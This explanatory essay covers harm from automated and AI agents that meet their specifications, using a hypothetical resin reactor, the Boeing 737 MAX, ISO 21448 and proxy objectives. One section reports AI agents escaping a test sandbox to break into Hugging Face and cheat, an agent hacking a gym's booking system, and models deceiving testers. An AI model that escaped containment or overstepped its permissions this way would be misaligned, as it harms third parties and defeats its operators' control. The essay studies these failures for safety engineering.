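# Harm from AI systems that behave as designed, and over-trust in automated decisions

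## How industrial plants are controlled, and what an AI agent adds

An automated system can hurt people or wreck equipment even when all its parts work and nobody has tampered with it. It may pursue the goal its designers gave it without the background knowledge that would have made a person stop, or it may interact with other machinery in a way nobody foresaw. The harm tends to grow when people trust the system's decisions more than its reliability warrants. These old problems of automation now also apply to industrial agents, which are AI systems that read plant data, decide on actions, and recommend them or carry them out on industrial equipment. Industrial agents are too new to have much of an accident record, so most of the evidence comes from older automation and from other fields.

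An industrial plant already has several layers of automation before an AI agent is added. Suppose a chemical company makes resin in a stirred steel tank. The reactor and its numbers are invented, but the equipment around it is standard. The reaction gives off heat, which is carried away by water flowing through a jacket around the tank. A hotter mixture reacts faster and so heats itself faster. If the reaction produces heat more quickly than the water removes it, the temperature climbs on its own until the contents boil over or the vessel bursts, which engineers call a runaway.

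### The feedback loop

The company wants the mixture at 80 °C, and this target value is called the setpoint. In its guide to operational technology (programmable systems that act on the physical world), NIST, the US standards institute, describes the usual way to keep a process at its setpoint. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, works out a correction and sends a command to an actuator, in this case the valve on the cooling water. The new flow changes the temperature, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. This is a closed loop. In an open loop the valve would follow preset settings regardless of the temperature, and in manual mode a person would adjust it. Smith (1970), an early survey of computer control, described the general task as keeping variables at their targets despite disturbances,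 such as a hot day that warms the cooling water.

The controller is usually a programmable industrial computer, and the rule inside it is often very simple. Let e be the measured temperature minus the setpoint. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adjusts the valve opening by

K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

where engineers choose the three constants by tuning. At 83 °C the first term opens the valve in proportion to the three-degree error. The second term adds up past errors, so a stubborn one-degree excess, perhaps from scale in the jacket, eventually forces the valve further open. The third responds to the speed of a rise before the rise has gone far. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), most controllers in the chemical industry are of this type, and they can respect a maximum reactor temperature only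 indirectly, through careful tuning. Nothing in the formula stands for the temperature at which the tank becomes dangerous.

Control loops can also be nested. The reactor's temperature controller may adjust the setpoint of a second loop, which controls the jacket temperature, instead of moving the valve itself. Whoever can change one setpoint can therefore move a chain of equipment without operating a valve directly.

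### Alarms, trips and separate protection

An operator watches the reactor on a control-room screen and can change its setpoints. An alarm sounds at 90 °C, and the operator must then act in time. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at about one in ten in a well-designed system. Exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one in a hundred, but HSE does not accept any lower estimate.

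At 100 °C an automatic safety trip shuts off the feed of raw material and opens an emergency cooling line. The trip acts without anyone's approval, and normally a person has to reset it afterwards. A related device, the interlock, blocks a dangerous action before it starts. For example, it keeps the feed valve shut while the stirrer is not turning, even if the operator or the control system sends a command to open it.

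Plants traditionally keep this protection apart from the control system for two reasons. First, HSE's *Functional safety* notes that companies normally design basic control systems for flexible operation and maximum production rather than to prevent accidents. Second, HSE accepts no claim that a control system without a safety rating fails less often than once in 100,000 hours, or roughly eleven years. Suppose that every such failure drives the reactor towards 100 °C, that the operator misses one alarm in ten and that the trip fails once in a hundred demands. A runaway should then happen about once in 11,000 years (11 × 10 × 100).

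The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the controller, the alarm and the trip all take their reading from one thermometer, and it sticks at 80 °C, none of the three responds, and a single fault leads to a runaway. HSE therefore wants designers to consider physical separation and different technology for the protective system, and to account for anything it shares with the control system, including power supplies and maintenance staff. A protection that limits or stops the process without relying on the agent, its data or its overseer is an independent safety layer. The calculation counts only failures, so it omits the demands placed on the operator and the trip when a control system works perfectly towards a bad setpoint.

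### Optimising within bounds

Many plants run further layers of software above the basic controllers. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a common arrangement. The top layer, real-time optimisation, calculates the most profitable operating point and passes it down as a setpoint. A supervisory layer then moves the process to that setpoint, usually with model predictive control, and the basic controllers carry out its commands within seconds.

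Model predictive control is the core of what engineers call advanced process control. At each sampling time the software predicts how the reactor will behave over, say, the next half hour under different sequences of moves. It chooses the sequence that minimises a total cost Σ c(x, u) subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) and g(x, u) ≤ 0. Here x is the state of the reactor, u the moves, f a mathematical model of the process and g the list of limits, for instance that the temperature must stay between 76 and 84 °C. The software carries out only the first move of that sequence, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Unlike a PID controller, it handles a temperature limit explicitly. Boder, in *Switching off*, calls the multivariable form the standard algorithm for advanced control in many process industries, from whole refinery units down to a single dryer in a food factory, though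 his subject is why operators turn it off.

So automation that searches for a better operating point by itself is not new. It is manageable because engineers wrote the cost function, the model and the limits beforehand, and because it outputs only a few numbers.

Plants gave computers this role gradually. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (Freilich, 1959) describes a 1956 experiment in which engineers from DuPont and the computer maker Burroughs linked a chemical process at Niagara Falls by telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia. The computer took in about ten measurements and calculated yields and material balances. Freilich described two ways to use such results. The operator could treat them as "operating guides" and reset the controllers by hand, or the computer could change the setpoints itself. Some installations could start with the first method and switch to the second once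 their owners had enough data and "operating confidence". If the computer stopped, the process would stay at its last settings, and the operator could always override the computer. In 1959, Texaco put a polymerisation process under the closed-loop control of a Ramo-Wooldridge computer, which raised efficiency and cut catalyst costs, according to the Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas*.

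Plants did not always move toward more computer control. An engineer's memoir, *We’ve Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), describes a mill control room where the knobs on the controllers turned by themselves as the computer changed their setpoints. Staff still often ran the processes manually, and the computer ended up as little more than a device for gathering data. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, a vendor-sponsored post from itotinsider, describes a steadier progression. In its account, advanced control moved over almost thirty years from read-only models in the 1970s, through recommendations and narrow autonomy, to supervised autonomy. That may well fit model predictive control, but it leaves out Texaco, which had reached that last stage in 1959, and the mill, which went back toward manual control.

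### What a language-model agent adds

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, which it does well enough to follow instructions in ordinary language. An agent combines the model with software that runs it repeatedly and gives it tools to search the manuals, query past measurements, run a simulation or write a setpoint. The software returns each result to the model before the next step.

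Suppose the reactor's operator types, "Finish this batch by six, keep the colour within specification, and remember that the cooling water is warm today." No cost function exists for that request. The agent might respond with a sequence of steps that nobody wrote in advance: look up the recipe, find last summer's batches, try three feed rates in a simulator, and then propose slowing the feed for an hour and lowering the temperature setpoint by two degrees.

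Researchers are seeking this flexibility. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) reports that conventional control is highly effective at numerical regulation but less flexible when people want to introduce a new operating intent quickly. It proposes a small language model that turns written requirements into control actions, and a validator that checks those actions before execution. The validator can be a digital twin, which is a simulation that mirrors the plant. The paper uses a small model because a cloud model responds with variable delay and requires the company to send sensitive plant data outside. *From Detection to Action* (2026) applies agents to fault recovery, where an agent must monitor the plant, devise a corrective plan and test it with tools. This is often difficult because knowledge of any one plant is scattered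 across many kinds of engineering document. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an early version of a system that could plan a production process flexibly but could not react to changes while the process ran. In the next version, agents could respond to events as they occurred and issue control commands through the digital twin.

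Model predictive control also computes moves that nobody specified in advance, so an AI agent differs from conventional control partly in degree. But engineers can state the full range of each output before they switch on a predictive controller. They cannot do this for an agent that picks its own sources, decides which variables matter and can write to any setpoint in the plant, so they can only restrict its tools and permissions.

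### Authority levels

The authority level is what the agent is allowed to do, regardless of its ability. The same model could run on the reactor at any of three levels. Suppose it detects that the flow of cooling water is falling.

| Authority level | What the agent does | Who changes the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Warns the operator and suggests a lower feed rate | The operator, by hand |
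| Act after human approval | Prepares a cut in the feed from 100 to 70 litres a minute and waits | The agent, once the operator approves |
| Act alone within fixed limits | Cuts the feed to 70 litres a minute at once; it may choose any rate from 60 to 100 and any temperature setpoint from 76 to 84 °C | The agent, with the operator free to override it |

At every level, the agent should have no control over the trip or the interlock. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating the advice of industrial language models, sets similar limits. It also allows authority to be reduced during an episode, for example when a sensor becomes doubtful, but never increased because of a stated need for more in the model's output.

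Freilich's operating guides only gave advice, and his automatic optimisation acted alone within limits, so these levels of autonomy are older than language models. Only part of the sixty years of experience with them applies to AI agents, because the earlier machines could only adjust a few known settings.

### Deployment in late 2026

Much of what vendors sell as agentic AI for industry does not control equipment. The trade publication TechTarget distinguishes coordination from control. Coordination means deciding which repair is urgent, which technician should go and which spare part to order. An agent might detect vibration in the reactor's cooling pump, open a work order and schedule the repair between two batches. Control means changing the reactor's feed or temperature. An agent that only coordinates can still cause harm if it schedules the pump repair too late, but a person has days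 to catch that mistake and perhaps minutes to catch a bad setpoint.

Surveys show that factories use a great deal of AI, but most of it is not agents that control the plant. In the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Survey* (2026), 76 per cent of manufacturers reported using vision systems and 66 per cent machine learning, yet only 28 per cent considered their factories even somewhat smart. Respondents expected adaptive process control to be among the technologies that grow most by 2028. In Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026* (2026), which covers more than 140 manufacturers, 84 per cent already got measurable value from AI, but they had scaled only a fifth of their use cases. Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026) found that 48 per cent of manufacturers were still at the pilot stage, compared with 34 per cent across industries, and that only 7 per cent of manufacturers had a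 tested plan for responding to an AI incident.

These figures combine uses of AI as different as label inspection and chatbots. The most relevant survey result comes from Parsec, and deserves some caution because the company sells manufacturing software. Its *72% of Manufacturers Have Adopted AI* (2026) surveyed 1,200 manufacturing leaders in February 2026 and found that 10 per cent had adopted AI widely, and that its use remains limited in core production and real-time operational control. No published survey seems to count the plants that let a language-model agent change a setpoint.

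For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in 12 companies about agents that help to write and check software, a field neighbouring plant control. Seven companies used only assistants in regular production. Four gave agents bounded tasks such as code review, and one ran several agents together. None let agents build complete software from a general request. Four companies were experimenting with more capable systems than they were willing to use in production, and output still had to pass human review. One participant called the comparison between developers and agents unfair, "since the agents do not have all the information."

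TechTarget's statement that production use is limited appears to draw on this same study, so the two should not count as separate evidence. The study also does not measure plant control. But trying an agent is less risky in software, because a developer can run tests and discard a bad result, while nobody can undo the overheating of a batch. If companies limit their use of agents in software, they are probably at least as careful with reactors. The evidence as of late 2026 suggests that agents do coordination work in some plants, that direct control by them is mostly confined to research and trials, and that manufacturers expect more of it. Governments expect it too, and several issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology in 2025.

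Suppose the resin company lets an agent run the reactor alone within fixed limits, and the agent stays within all of them. The thermometer is accurate, the valve responds to every command, the trip passed its last test and no intruder has touched the network. What can still go wrong?

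## What it means for a system to behave as designed

An AI agent that controls a chemical reactor can ruin a batch without breaking any of its rules. Suppose the engineers tested its limits one at a time, during a cold spring. The reactor stayed under control at 80 °C with a feed of 100 litres a minute, and at 84 °C with a slower feed. On a hot afternoon in July, the operator asks for the batch by six. The agent sets the feed to 100 litres a minute and the temperature to 84 °C, which its permissions allow but the engineers never tested together. The cooling water is too warm to carry away that much heat. The mixture passes 90 °C, the operator is busy with another tank and misses the alarm, and at 100 °C the safety trip shuts off the feed. The company loses the batch and has to rely on its last protection, even though every component worked as specified.

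### From intent to behaviour

Engineers can trace such a mistake through four stages. The intent is what the people responsible want from the system, including what they never wrote down. Here they want good resin by six and a reactor that stays under control. The specification is the set of goals, rules and limits they gave the system, in this case the operator's request and the permitted ranges for feed and temperature. The implementation is the equipment, software and trained model that should meet the specification. The behaviour is what happens in the plant.

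The failure on the hot afternoon came from a mismatch between what the engineers intended and what they specified. They wanted limits that would keep the reactor coolable, but the limits they wrote do so only while the water is cold. The lost batch is an example of harm from designed behaviour, which means harm that a system causes while meeting its specification, with no broken part or attacker needed to explain it. The same reactor could also overheat for other reasons.

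| Kind of failure | Where the chain breaks | How the reactor overheats |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Between specification and behaviour, because a part breaks or the software differs from what the engineers specified | The thermometer sticks at 80 °C, or a programming error lets the agent choose 94 °C |
| Intrusion | Wherever an outsider alters the specification, the software or the data | Somebody with a stolen password raises the temperature limit to 94 °C |
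| Misuse | At the point of use, because people run the system outside the conditions its engineers specified | The operator makes a more reactive resin that the engineers never approved for the agent |
| Harm from designed behaviour | Between intent and specification | The agent combines the highest feed with the highest temperature on a hot day |

The kind of failure matters because the remedies differ. A second thermometer guards against a stuck one, and better passwords guard against a thief. Neither would have saved the batch in July, nor would more dependable parts, because the system would still have followed the same bad plan.

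### Reliability and safety

The engineer Nancy Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that her profession often confuses reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions:

R(t) = P(requirements met from time 0 to t | assumed operating conditions)

Safety is the absence of accidents, and an accident is an unplanned event that causes an unacceptable loss. The formula for reliability, R(t), contains no term for loss, so a system that does great damage can still have an R(t) close to 1 if its requirements permit the damage.

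Leveson gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew about this noise and considered it normal, but they had told the software's developers that such signals would mean the craft had landed. The software therefore shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so by the engineering definition neither failed.

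A system can also be safe without being reliable. An operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable in Leveson's sense, yet operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that turned out to be dangerous in the circumstances. Leveson blames the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly on operators who did follow their instructions. Sometimes making a system more reliable makes it less safe. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it holds more pressure when it does burst and may do more damage.

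To deal with such conflicts, Leveson separates requirements from constraints. Requirements come from the organisation's purpose, which for a chemical plant is to make chemicals. Constraints limit how it may pursue that purpose. For example, it must not poison the neighbours. A plant that makes its product every day while leaking toxic gas is reliable but unsafe. In the resin example, "finish by six" was a requirement. The missing constraint was that the reaction must never produce more heat than the jacket can remove in that day's weather.

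Her definition of failure is awkward because it allows requirements to be "either specified or assumed". If an unwritten assumption counts as a requirement, then the agent did fail in July, since everybody assumed that it would not overheat the reactor. Counting only the requirements people actually gave the system avoids this problem, but then a system with fewer requirements is harder to fault. An agent told only to finish the batch by six can behave "as designed" in almost any way that gets the batch finished on time. This matters more for language-model agents than for older controllers, because an operator can now set a language-model agent to work with a single sentence.

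Leveson believes that accidents in which no part has failed are becoming more common as systems grow more complex. She told MIT News that engineers could once test simple electromechanical systems exhaustively and remove design errors before use, but that they cannot do this for systems with a lot of software. An agent that writes its own sequence of steps is even harder to test exhaustively.

### A standard for cars that work and are still dangerous

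The car industry has turned a similar distinction into a standard. The older ISO 26262 series covers hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from what it calls functional insufficiencies, of which there are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is an incomplete or wrong written description of what the car should do. One of ISO's examples is a cruise control that follows the car in front too closely because nobody fully specified the distance. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor.

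An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a motorway. The system's recognition was always poor, but it took the circumstances around the sign to trigger the error. Similarly, the resin agent's permitted ranges were insufficient from the first day, and the warm water in July was the trigger. Months of good batches were weak evidence that the limits were sound, because the water had not yet been that warm.

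ISO concedes that one could call these insufficiencies systematic faults, which would bring them under the older ISO 26262 series. It treats them separately because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it, and an engineer who looks only for departures will not question the intended function.

The three standards match the table above fairly well, with ISO 26262 covering faults, ISO/SAE 21434 covering attacks, and ISO 21448 covering insufficiencies. Misuse fits less neatly because ISO excludes deliberate abuse but includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising an assisted-driving system. ISO notes that overconfidence in the system's performance can lead to such misuse. By this reasoning, a vendor who expects operators to watch an agent all night has to account for their inattention.

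ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles in series production, so it does not govern a chemical plant. It also excludes functions with well-established tests, such as airbags. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's copy of the ISO entry. The standard's division of causes carries over easily to the plant, but some of its methods may not. A carmaker can look for rare triggering conditions by driving thousands of identical vehicles, but the resin company has only one reactor.

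### The Boeing 737 MAX

Real accidents rarely fit a single category. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it found that the larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. It added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

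The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigations of both MAX crashes, describes MCAS's rule in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS acted when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors showed an angle of attack above a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse its action with switches. If the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

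On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. In about the last six minutes, the automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered every push except the last few, which they countered only in part. All 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the sensors differed by about 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

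MCAS responded to those readings as Boeing had specified, but the readings were false. On the Lion Air aircraft, the cause was a misaligned sensor, according to Bellamy's (2019) account of the final report. The crashes therefore fall outside the strict definition of harm from designed behaviour, because any explanation of them has to include a false sensor reading.

Malfunction alone does not explain the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Sensors eventually fail, and the specification allowed MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor. Boeing had considered unintended MCAS movement in its safety assessment and classed it as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. The NTSB points out that the test did not include a false sensor reading, so the pilots did not face its other effects. On the accident flights, the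 captain's control column shook to warn of a stall while alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

Boeing had assumed, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would readily recognise the movement and correct it at once. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous activation and concluded that the condition could be catastrophic, according to a US House investigation reported by Fortune (2020). Although the assumption was too weak to rely on for the aircraft's safety, it had some basis, because the crew on the same Lion Air aircraft's previous flight met the same false reading, switched off the electric trim and landed.

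The software also differed from its specification. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian committee that investigated the Lion Air crash, the certified design included an alert on every aircraft when the two sensors disagreed. The installed software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT believes the alert would probably have led engineers to the faulty sensor after the previous flight. Boeing's manuals and training did not mention MCAS. The investigators also found problems in maintenance and crew coordination. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) counts nine contributing factors in their report.

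In a mixed case like this, investigators can ask whether fixing each fault alone would have prevented the harm. A working sensor would have saved the Lion Air flight that day. A rule that required both sensors to agree would probably have saved both flights, and others after them. If the resin company's agent takes the reactor's temperature from a single thermometer, the company can likewise replace the thermometer each time it sticks or specify what the agent must do when a reading looks wrong.

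### A misplaced decimal

In February 2026, the consultancy Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner (2026) says the cause may be a well-intentioned engineer, a faulty update script or "a misplaced decimal" rather than hackers or a natural disaster. In its hypothetical example, a model that balances a power grid misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off power to whole regions.

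Gartner gives no method, data or probability in the announcement, and refers clients to a further report. It does not specify how large or how long a shutdown must be to count. Gartner sells advice to the executives it urges to prepare. The forecast is best read as a consultancy's opinion that the danger is serious, and it adds no evidence about how likely such a shutdown is.

The scenario is still a good test of the definition. Suppose an engineer means to let the resin agent raise the temperature setpoint by at most 0.5 °C a minute but types 5, and the agent then heats the reactor at ten times the intended maximum rate, as its settings allow. If the company's design document says 0.5, this is an implementation error, because the typed value is a bad copy of the documented one. It looks like harm from designed behaviour because settings are part of the specification.

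The answer depends on whether a written document has authority over the setting. If one does, a colleague can compare the two and catch the slip. If the design document itself specifies 5 because its writer misjudged the reactor, comparing the two won't reveal the error, and somebody has to question the number on physical grounds. Most of the remedies Gartner recommends would help in both cases. They include an override for authorised staff, trials on a digital twin, and monitoring that can reverse a change. A digital twin exposes a bad number only if it represents the part of the plant that the number affects.

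### Agents that became the intruders

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents used a security flaw to get out of their closed environment and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and gained access to secret information that could help them cheat. OpenAI explained that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution", according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

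This was an intrusion for Hugging Face, but it is harder to classify for OpenAI, because no outsider had tampered with the agents or told them to attack the platform. They were pursuing the goal of the test. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that in such incidents an AI successfully pursues its objective in a way that its operator did not intend. By that description, the failure was a gap between what the operator intended and what it specified, as with the resin batch.

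The comparison holds only in part. A closed environment is a limit in the specification, written in software instead of words. The agents crossed it while pursuing their specified goal, so they did not behave fully as designed. The limit also had a flaw, which is an ordinary implementation fault. The same article has a clearer example. An Australian man reportedly used an agent to get a place in a busy Pilates class, and it hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation. The man presumably wanted a place obtained by fair means and had not thought to say so.

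Experts disagree about how significant these events are. Thickstun warns against treating every incident as a case of "rogue AI", and notes that AI companies gain from stories about how powerful their systems are. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, finds the publicity explanation harder to believe now that similar behaviour has appeared elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped test environments three times, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported unprompted deception by models from two companies. Schneier's view is more convincing on whether the behaviour is real, because several organisations have now described it in their own tests, but those reports don't establish how often it would occur outside tests.

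An agent that runs a reactor has a different goal from one in a cybersecurity test, and fewer reasons to look for security flaws. The breach still weakens the assumption that an agent in a plant can act only through the tools on its list. Engineers who rely on restricted permissions need to know that the restrictions work against a capable program that has a reason to get around them.

### Does a trained model have a design?

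The discussion so far rests on the assumption that somebody designed the behaviour in question, which is plainly true of a PID controller. An engineer chose its three constants and can calculate the valve opening for any history of temperatures. A language model produces its output from billions of numbers that a training process adjusted, and no engineer chose them individually to produce a particular response to warm cooling water. Wam Voster, the analyst behind Gartner's forecast, says that even developers cannot always predict how small configuration changes will affect such a model.

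People design much of what surrounds a model. They select the training data and rewards, write the instructions, and decide which tools the agent gets. In a vocabulary note on the conditions under which an automated car is "designed to function", ISO explains that "designed" means "specified", which suggests a practical way to use the word for AI models. On that reading, a trained model has a design to the extent that people have specified what it must do. An engineer can compare its behaviour with the specification without knowing how the network produced that behaviour.

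This usage separates two mistakes that look alike from the control room. Suppose the recipe calls for 70 litres a minute, but the agent misreads it and sets 100. No part has broken, but the agent has not met its specification, and ISO would call this a performance insufficiency. If the agent sets 100 because its instructions permit that rate and reward speed, it has met its specification. The company should look for a better model in the first case and write better instructions in the second.

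The distinction works only if the specification is clear enough to check. A laboratory can measure whether the resin's colour is within range, but nobody can say for certain whether an agent has obeyed an instruction to run the reactor sensibly. Training rewards are also part of the specification, and they are often proxy objectives, measurable quantities that stand in for what people want. If a model has learned to earn its reward in a way that its written instructions forbid, it satisfies one part of its specification by violating another. Somebody then has to decide which part takes priority before anyone can say whether the model behaved as designed.

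### Is "as designed" an excuse?

Saying that a system behaved as designed can sound like a defence. Leveson's book opens with a remark by T. Cuyler Young that people treat technology as a force with a will of its own, through which "we can excuse ourselves". A vendor might argue that its agent met the specification, that nothing was defective, and that the harm was therefore the operator's fault or nobody's. But the vendor often writes the specification too, and can make it easier to meet by promising less.

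But people write and approve specifications. A well-maintained bearing may still break at random, whereas Leveson observes that the design errors behind unsafe interactions are not random events. Saying that a system behaved as designed therefore directs attention to the people who decided what it should do. For example, although MCAS had followed its rule, the Democratic majority concluded in the House committee's report on the 737 MAX that "Boeing failed in its design and development of the MAX", as quoted in Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. It also blamed the FAA for its oversight.

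*Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper from MIT, argues that a thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accidents, even though engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system. The resin company's engineers only had to calculate how much heat the jacket could remove in the worst weather and compare it with the most heat that the agent could cause the reaction to produce. They did not have to imagine that particular July afternoon to do this.

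The objection still partly holds when many people write the specification. Boeing was responsible for the whole aircraft, but the resin agent's behavior depended on the company that trained the model, the firm that connected it to the plant, the engineers who set its limits and the operator who typed the request. Each of them can truthfully say that their part worked. "It behaved as designed" is therefore useful only if the speaker adds whose specification it was and what that person left out.

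### What developers want and what workers want

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tried to measure how often AI incidents at work stem from developers' choices. They used a language model to pick out 286 workplace incidents from 1,256 in a public database. Separately, they asked 202 workers and 197 developers what an AI system should be like for each of 171 office tasks. The questions used twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as practical or imaginative, and fast or explainable.

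The language model then read news reports of the incidents. It identified the tasks involved and judged which traits the AI had shown and whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had shown the opposite trait. The researchers called a system misaligned if it had a trait that workers did not want and that had contributed to the incident. They attributed the misalignment to developers if the surveyed developers preferred the unwanted trait.

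Of the 214 incidents that matched a task in the survey, 179 (about 84 per cent) involved misalignment. Because one incident can involve several tasks, the researchers counted 378 cases of a misaligned task and attributed 74 per cent of these to developers. The most common mismatch was a system that gave basic answers where workers wanted precise ones. In legal work, the usual problem was an imaginative system that invented court cases.

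The 84 per cent figure is less striking than it looks. Hardly any worker wants an imprecise system, so the method can count an ordinary wrong answer as a conflict between the traits "basic" and "precise". It is also easy to find some mismatch among twelve pairs of traits. The researchers checked samples of the language model's judgements and found close agreement, but for the traits they reviewed its answers instead of making their own judgements from scratch. The database contains only incidents, so we can't tell from it how many equally mismatched systems caused no trouble.

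The attribution to developers is weaker. The 197 developers surveyed, all in the United States, did not build the systems in the incidents. They said what they would prefer, and the paper infers from their answers what other developers had deliberately designed. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The abstract mentions 1,524 incident reports where the text has 1,256 incidents, and the 293 cases attributed to developers are 77.5 per cent of 378, not the stated 73.6. The survey does suggest that developers value speed and efficiency more than the workers who will use their systems do. It cannot establish that this difference caused three quarters of the cases, and its computer-based tasks are quite different from running a reactor.

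In one of the incidents, Amazon used software to manage drivers in its Flex delivery service. According to De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, the company automated dismissals based largely on punctuality, with little human review. Drivers lost points for delays caused by traffic, bad weather or a difficult route. Although the software could measure lateness accurately, lateness was a poor measure of a driver's work on a day when the road was blocked.

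## Optimising a goal without the context behind it

Lateness was probably a fair guide to how well a driver worked until Amazon made it grounds for dismissal. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

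An AI agent that optimises a proxy objective constantly searches for whatever improves its score, and the score covers only what somebody wrote down.

### A warehouse that saves power

Suppose a confectionery company lets an agent choose the temperature setpoint of a warehouse full of chocolate, anywhere from 15 to 21 °C, and tells it to minimise the cost of electricity. The figures are invented. Cooling takes 100 kW of power at a setpoint of 15 °C and 4 kW less for each degree above that. At 0.20 euros per kilowatt-hour, an hour's electricity at setpoint T costs, in euros,

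E(T) = 0.20 × [100 − 4(T − 15)] = 20 − 0.80(T − 15)

Each extra degree saves 0.80 euros, so the agent chooses 21 °C, the warmest setting it may use. Power falls to 76 kW and the company saves 4.80 euros an hour.

The objective leaves out the chocolate, which spoils above 19 °C at a cost of 30 euros an hour for each degree. The company's full cost is

C(T) = E(T) + 30 × max(0, T − 19)

| Setpoint | Power | Electricity per hour | Spoilage per hour | Full cost per hour |
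|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 100 kW | €20.00 | €0 | €20.00 |
| 17 °C | 92 kW | €18.40 | €0 | €18.40 |
| 19 °C | 84 kW | €16.80 | €0 | €16.80 |
| 20 °C | 80 kW | €16.00 | €30 | €46.00 |
| 21 °C | 76 kW | €15.20 | €60 | €75.20 |

Each degree lowers the full cost by 0.80 euros up to 19 °C and raises it by 29.20 euros above that. The best setpoint is therefore 19 °C, which saves 3.20 euros an hour. The agent goes two degrees further, which saves another 1.60 euros but spoils 60 euros' worth of chocolate.

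Between 15 and 19 °C, the proxy and the full cost both fall as the temperature rises, so a cautious trial at 17 or 18 °C would have confirmed that saving power saves money. A weaker optimiser that raised the temperature gradually and stopped at 18 °C would have left the chocolate intact. The agent solved its problem perfectly and ruined the chocolate, but the power readings would still indicate success.

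Companies can avoid this by setting a limit on whatever the goal leaves out. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, uses AI models that recommend operating conditions that keep energy use low and the product within its specification. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that average daily steam consumption fell by 6 per cent after operators of one distillation process got a dashboard based on such a model in late 2024. The figure comes from Evonik's own researchers, who report an association, so other changes at the plant may have contributed. Product quality was part of the specification from the start, and operators reviewed the recommendations before adjusting anything.

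### Why optimisers use up what the goal leaves out

The warehouse agent chose 21 °C, the worst setting for the chocolate. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that we should expect this kind of result from an incomplete objective. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, such as cheap power, fresh chocolate and quiet machinery, but give a robot a proxy objective that covers only J of them, where J < L. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

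"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the robot's optimisation settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score. So it would not yet have reached its optimum.

The minimum may be harmless, so the theorem alone does not imply a disaster. A second theorem gives the condition for one. Roughly, if gains in other attributes cannot make up for an endless decline in one, and the neglected attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's overall welfare below any given level. In the warehouse, the neglected attribute cannot fall very far because the permitted range stops at 21 °C. If the range extended to 25 °C and the costs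 followed the same pattern, the agent would choose 25 °C and spoilage would cost 180 euros an hour instead of 60.

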